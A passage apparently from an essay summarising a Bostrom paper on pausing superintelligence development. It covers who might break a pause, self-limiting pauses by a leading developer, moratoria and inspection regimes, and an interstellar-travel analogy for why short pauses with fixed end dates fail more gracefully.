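The paper is more useful as a guide to who might break a pause. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A pause on superintelligence would put the most pressure on the worst off, who would have a strong moral claim to an exception. Better medicine would reduce this pressure. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry no more risk of death for them than a wait of less than ten years does now.

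### Pauses that fail gracefully

A pause fails gracefully if people are no worse off after a breach than if they had never tried. Bostrom thinks a pause is most likely to fail gracefully if the leading AI developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no inspectors or treaty. He calls it "self-limiting" because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the developer ends the pause in time, it never has to let a less careful rival get ahead. But the lead might last only a few months.

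Bostrom considers a moratorium imposed by one government riskier, especially if it exempts military work, because development may move into secret programmes. An international ban with good inspections could prevent that, but if it worked everywhere, nobody would be left to restart the technology and the ban might become permanent. With weaker enforcement, only the least cooperative states would continue development. He sees more promise in a limited agreement in which two closely matched rivals stop their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that the computers are idle.

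A short pause with good inspections reduces what each side risks by trusting the other, but doesn't remove the risk. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) considers a slowdown that begins at agreed risk thresholds and covers only the few actors able to build the most capable systems. It concludes that the main obstacle is political, because governments increasingly connect AI with survival and military advantage.

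It matters a great deal whether a pause lapses or somebody breaks it. If everyone knows that a ban on interstellar travel will end on a certain date unless they renew it, the careful groups can have their ships ready. In the earlier example of 20 groups, the two careful ones would leave with the other 18 and still receive a tenth of the galaxy, and they would have had extra time to decide what to do with it. If someone breaks the ban without warning, the careful groups may receive nothing. A series of short pauses with known end dates is therefore safer than one long pause, if each holds until its end date and people can prepare openly for that date.

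A group with a fleet ready for the agreed date could also leave early, so people would still need limits on how many ships each group built. Those limits would also reduce the overhang, which would otherwise grow as people kept building. They would have to cover factories as well as ships, because a group that could build a fleet in a week would have little need to keep one ready.

People could also agree in advance on what would happen after a breach. The agreement could let every group leave at once while keeping basic protections for anyone living in the new settlements. These rules would do little to stop a defector who was already far away, but they could keep the remaining groups from fighting one another while they decided how to respond. The groups could also publish their findings throughout the pause, so that even those who left in a hurry would take the best available answers with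 them.

When one launch could decide the outcome, nobody has found a way to limit the damage if a single, very long ban fails. Anyone proposing such a ban would have to argue either that it was very likely to hold, or that not pausing would be so bad that a failed pause could hardly be worse.
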